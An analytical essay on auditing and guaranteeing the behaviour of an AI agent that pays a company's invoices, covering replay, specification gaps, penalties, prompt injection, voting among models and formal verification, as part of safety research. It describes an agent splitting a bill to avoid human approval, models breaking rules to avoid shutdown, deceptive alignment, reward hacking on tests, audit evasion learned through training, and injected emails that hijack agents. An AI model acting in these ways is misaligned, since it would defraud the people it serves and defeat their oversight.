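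Even a perfect replay can't show that an invoice is false. In PeerReview, the auditor compares a machine with a reference program that defines correct behaviour. Here the reference program is the language model itself, so if the model invented an invoice, the replay will reproduce it. The match proves only that the supplier didn't swap the model or alter its output. Qin and colleagues similarly note that their definition requires the logits to be the same every time, but not to be the ones the model should have produced.

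Replay can still help find a cause. The company could remove a suspicious email from the input and run the model again with the same seed. If the false invoice disappears, the email may have caused it. The company should repeat this with several seeds, because any change to the input can alter the output by chance.

### Obeying the letter of an instruction

The company can prove the model itself at fault only if the output broke a rule. Suppose the company tells the model to ask a human before making any payment over 50 euros. The model receives a bill for 90 euros and proposes two payments of 45. The log is complete and every signature is valid, but they don't prove misbehaviour because the model broke no rule. If the company forbids splitting bills, the model can still avoid asking a human by getting the supplier to send two smaller bills.

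Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider this gap between what people specify and what they intend one of the central problems of AI safety. Designers often replace a vague concept such as harm with something they can measure. The substitute may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. Designers could instead forbid a system to give advice it believes is harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that this requires a reliable way to tell what the system believes.

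The covert model also depends on a precise specification. Cheating in this model means achieving something that would be impossible with a trusted broker, so someone has to specify what the broker would do. That is easy when two people compare prices, but nobody has done it for an instruction like "handle our bills sensibly". Without a specification, the deterrence factor depends on what a particular auditor considers improper. A second language model could judge the first, but its verdict wouldn't be a proof of misbehaviour, since a different judge might disagree.

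Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule for the whole system can be easier to write than a rule for one part. For example, engineers can define a collision without defining what it means for a car's software to recognise every object correctly. The daily cap is a rule for the whole system, and it limits what a misaligned model can do. But it gives no grounds for accusing the model, because if the cap failed, the fault would be in the code.

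### What could a language model lose?

A deterrent needs a penalty, and the obvious ones are shutdown, lost access and retraining. Shutting down one copy only cuts short a task that was about to end. Withdrawing the weights prevents all future copies, which matters to the present one only if it cares what they do. Losing access to the mail matters only to a model that wants to use it later. Retraining may change the preferences that gave the model a reason to avoid it. For example, a model that wants supplier X to prosper may no longer care about supplier X after retraining.

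Arguably, models will dislike all of these penalties whatever their aims, because a model can achieve almost any long-term aim more easily if it keeps running, keeps its access and keeps that aim. The experiments described earlier, in which models broke rules to avoid a shutdown, are consistent with this. But the argument doesn't apply to a model without long-term aims, and other evidence suggests models' preferences are unstable. Some of OpenAI's agents risked ending their own runs to help others, and in Shkolnikov's trading experiment, the phrasing of a question strongly affected whether models preferred to conceal the truth.

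A penalty deters a model from cheating only if the model still expects to lose something by being caught. Suppose the penalty is just large enough for a 20 percent audit rate to deter the model. The model then reads in an email that the company will replace it tomorrow whatever it does. If the model believes this, it expects to lose nothing by being caught. Any audit rate below 100 percent then leaves an incentive to cheat, even if the code holds payments for audit.

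Retraining can still be useful as a repair. It may remove the model's tendency to propose false invoices even if the prospect of retraining never deterred the model.

### Aims that past behaviour doesn't reveal

The BAR model requires the designer to know a rational component's utility function before the system runs. The designer can't assume that this function matches the developer's training goal because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a system may not adopt that goal as intended.

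Researchers have also tried to infer a reward function from behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data don't identify a single function, even with infinite data. Suppose the model has handled a thousand invoices correctly. It may want the company to pay genuine invoices, it may want the auditor's approval, or it may be waiting for an opportunity worth the risk. All three aims fit this record equally well, but they predict different behaviour when a false invoice would be profitable and hard to detect. People usually can't interpret the inferred function, which also depends heavily on assumptions about how behaviour reflects preferences.

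### When the model works for a stranger

The model's own aims may not matter if it follows a prompt injection, such as instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, language models inherently don't distinguish between instructions and data. The post recommends treating a model as a "confusable deputy", meaning a component that can be tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

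This undermines several of the weaker assumptions at once:

- A rational model of the component would need the utility function of whoever wrote the email.
- The risk of an audit doesn't deter that person, because the supplier firm loses its deposit if the auditor catches the false invoice.
- The signed evidence leads to the model and its supplier, while the person who wrote the email has signed nothing.
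- One email can reach every copy of the model, so the number of faulty components can exceed the assumed limit.

The audit still catches 20 percent of false payments.

Attempts to teach models to resist such instructions have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke twelve well-known defences by adapting the attacks to each one. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret the researchers had given them. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked the answers before users saw them, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But code can recognise a leaked secret more easily than a false invoice.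 *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that even the most robust models remain vulnerable to groups of attacking agents that share information.

Newer defences therefore limit what the model can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes injection in tool-using agents as an authorisation problem. It also warns that researchers have tested these defences only against fixed sets of attacks. A proof under demonic choice would also cover attacks not yet invented, as long as the code matches its description.

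### Harm that audits can't undo and faults they can't see

Neither deterrence nor accountability is enough for irreversible harm, such as a leaked secret or an injured person. Dalrymple and colleagues compare advanced AI with aircraft and nuclear plants, whose makers must provide strong evidence of safety in advance. They argue that tests alone are not strong enough evidence. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Similarly, a year of clean audits is weak evidence of what the model will do after fraudsters have learned how the company works.

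Training can also make an audit less informative. Suppose the code sends every payment to the auditor, who phones the supplier. The call exposes invoices that the model invented alone, but not those that a dishonest supplier confirms. In the first year, the model proposes 90 false invoices of the first kind and ten of the second, so the auditor catches 90 percent. The developer then trains the model not to repeat whatever the auditor caught. The next year, the model proposes only the ten invoices that a supplier will confirm. The auditor catches none of them, so the fraud appears to have stopped.

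Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more deliberate version, called deceptive alignment, in which a system recognises features unique to a test and behaves well only when they are present. Tests can't easily rule this out. A proof under demonic choice avoids the problem because it covers every behaviour that training could produce. AI control researchers make a similar assumption when they design safeguards to work even if a model tries to defeat them.

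In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple says that a model being trained to write code can sometimes pass tests without solving the task. A program that accepts only a proof covering all cases is much harder to trick, though the model could still exploit a mistake in the property to be proved.

### Voting among different models

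deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose applying Byzantine fault tolerance to AI. They reject crash-tolerant protocols because an AI module may produce misleading output. In their design, 3t + 1 modules receive the same input and propose an action, and the system acts only if a quorum agrees. Tolerating even one faulty module takes about four times the computation. They recommend modules with different designs and training data, ideally from different vendors.

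deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that one shared design flaw can make more than t modules faulty, and that modules with the same flawed objective could "*consistently agree on a bad decision*". Prompt injection adds a further difficulty. Since all the modules receive the same input, they all read the same malicious email. Using different vendors helps only if their models don't fall for the same instructions.

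deVadoss and Artzt also suggest requiring unanimity for especially sensitive actions. With four modules, a single correct one could then stop a false payment even if the other three were faulty. But a single faulty module could also block every payment. The company might accept this for large transfers that it can't reverse, but it couldn't pay its everyday bills this way.

### What does the worst case cost?

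A guarantee against every possible behaviour can forbid useful work. Noninterference, for example, requires that untrusted content have no influence on protected actions, so a model that pays the amount stated in a supplier's email would violate it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, therefore considers noninterference too strong for useful agents.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't also leak. For example, both may tell a supplier that its bill has been paid. But the real agent is insecure if an email can make it reveal the company's lowest price in a pending sale, which the reference agent would never do. The attacker still chooses how the real model responds to instructions,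 so Dongol keeps the worst-case assumption about injection and weakens the guarantee. The guarantee covers leaks and doesn't establish that an invoice is genuine.

Experiments also show that strict guarantees can make an agent less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) discusses CaMeL, a system that keeps trusted and untrusted data apart. On simulated banking tasks, turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness. An agent built with the LLMbda calculus, which tracks where every piece of data came from, was about as useful as CaMeL without the checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. A strict guarantee therefore doesn't always have to halve usefulness, though this result comes from one benchmark.

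Another objection is that proofs cover too little of what matters. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody could measure starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees in the real world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker welcomes AI that helps write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work and says that using only such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

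Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader kind of proof, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows how reliably the AI system meets the specification in that model. Parts of the world model can be probabilistic. Where human behaviour is too complex to predict, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check all of them, which applies demonic choice to people instead of machines.

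They reply to the objection about complexity that every safety method relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them true. In one of their examples, the world model has at most a small probability q of being wrong at each step. A property proved for n steps then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37 percent after a thousand steps.

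ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed, aimed to put these ideas into practice. It hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, ARIA announced that it would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because general models were improving faster than expected. Ammann reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now puts cybersecurity first, and Dalrymple's leading example in the 2025 interview was a formally verified firewall.
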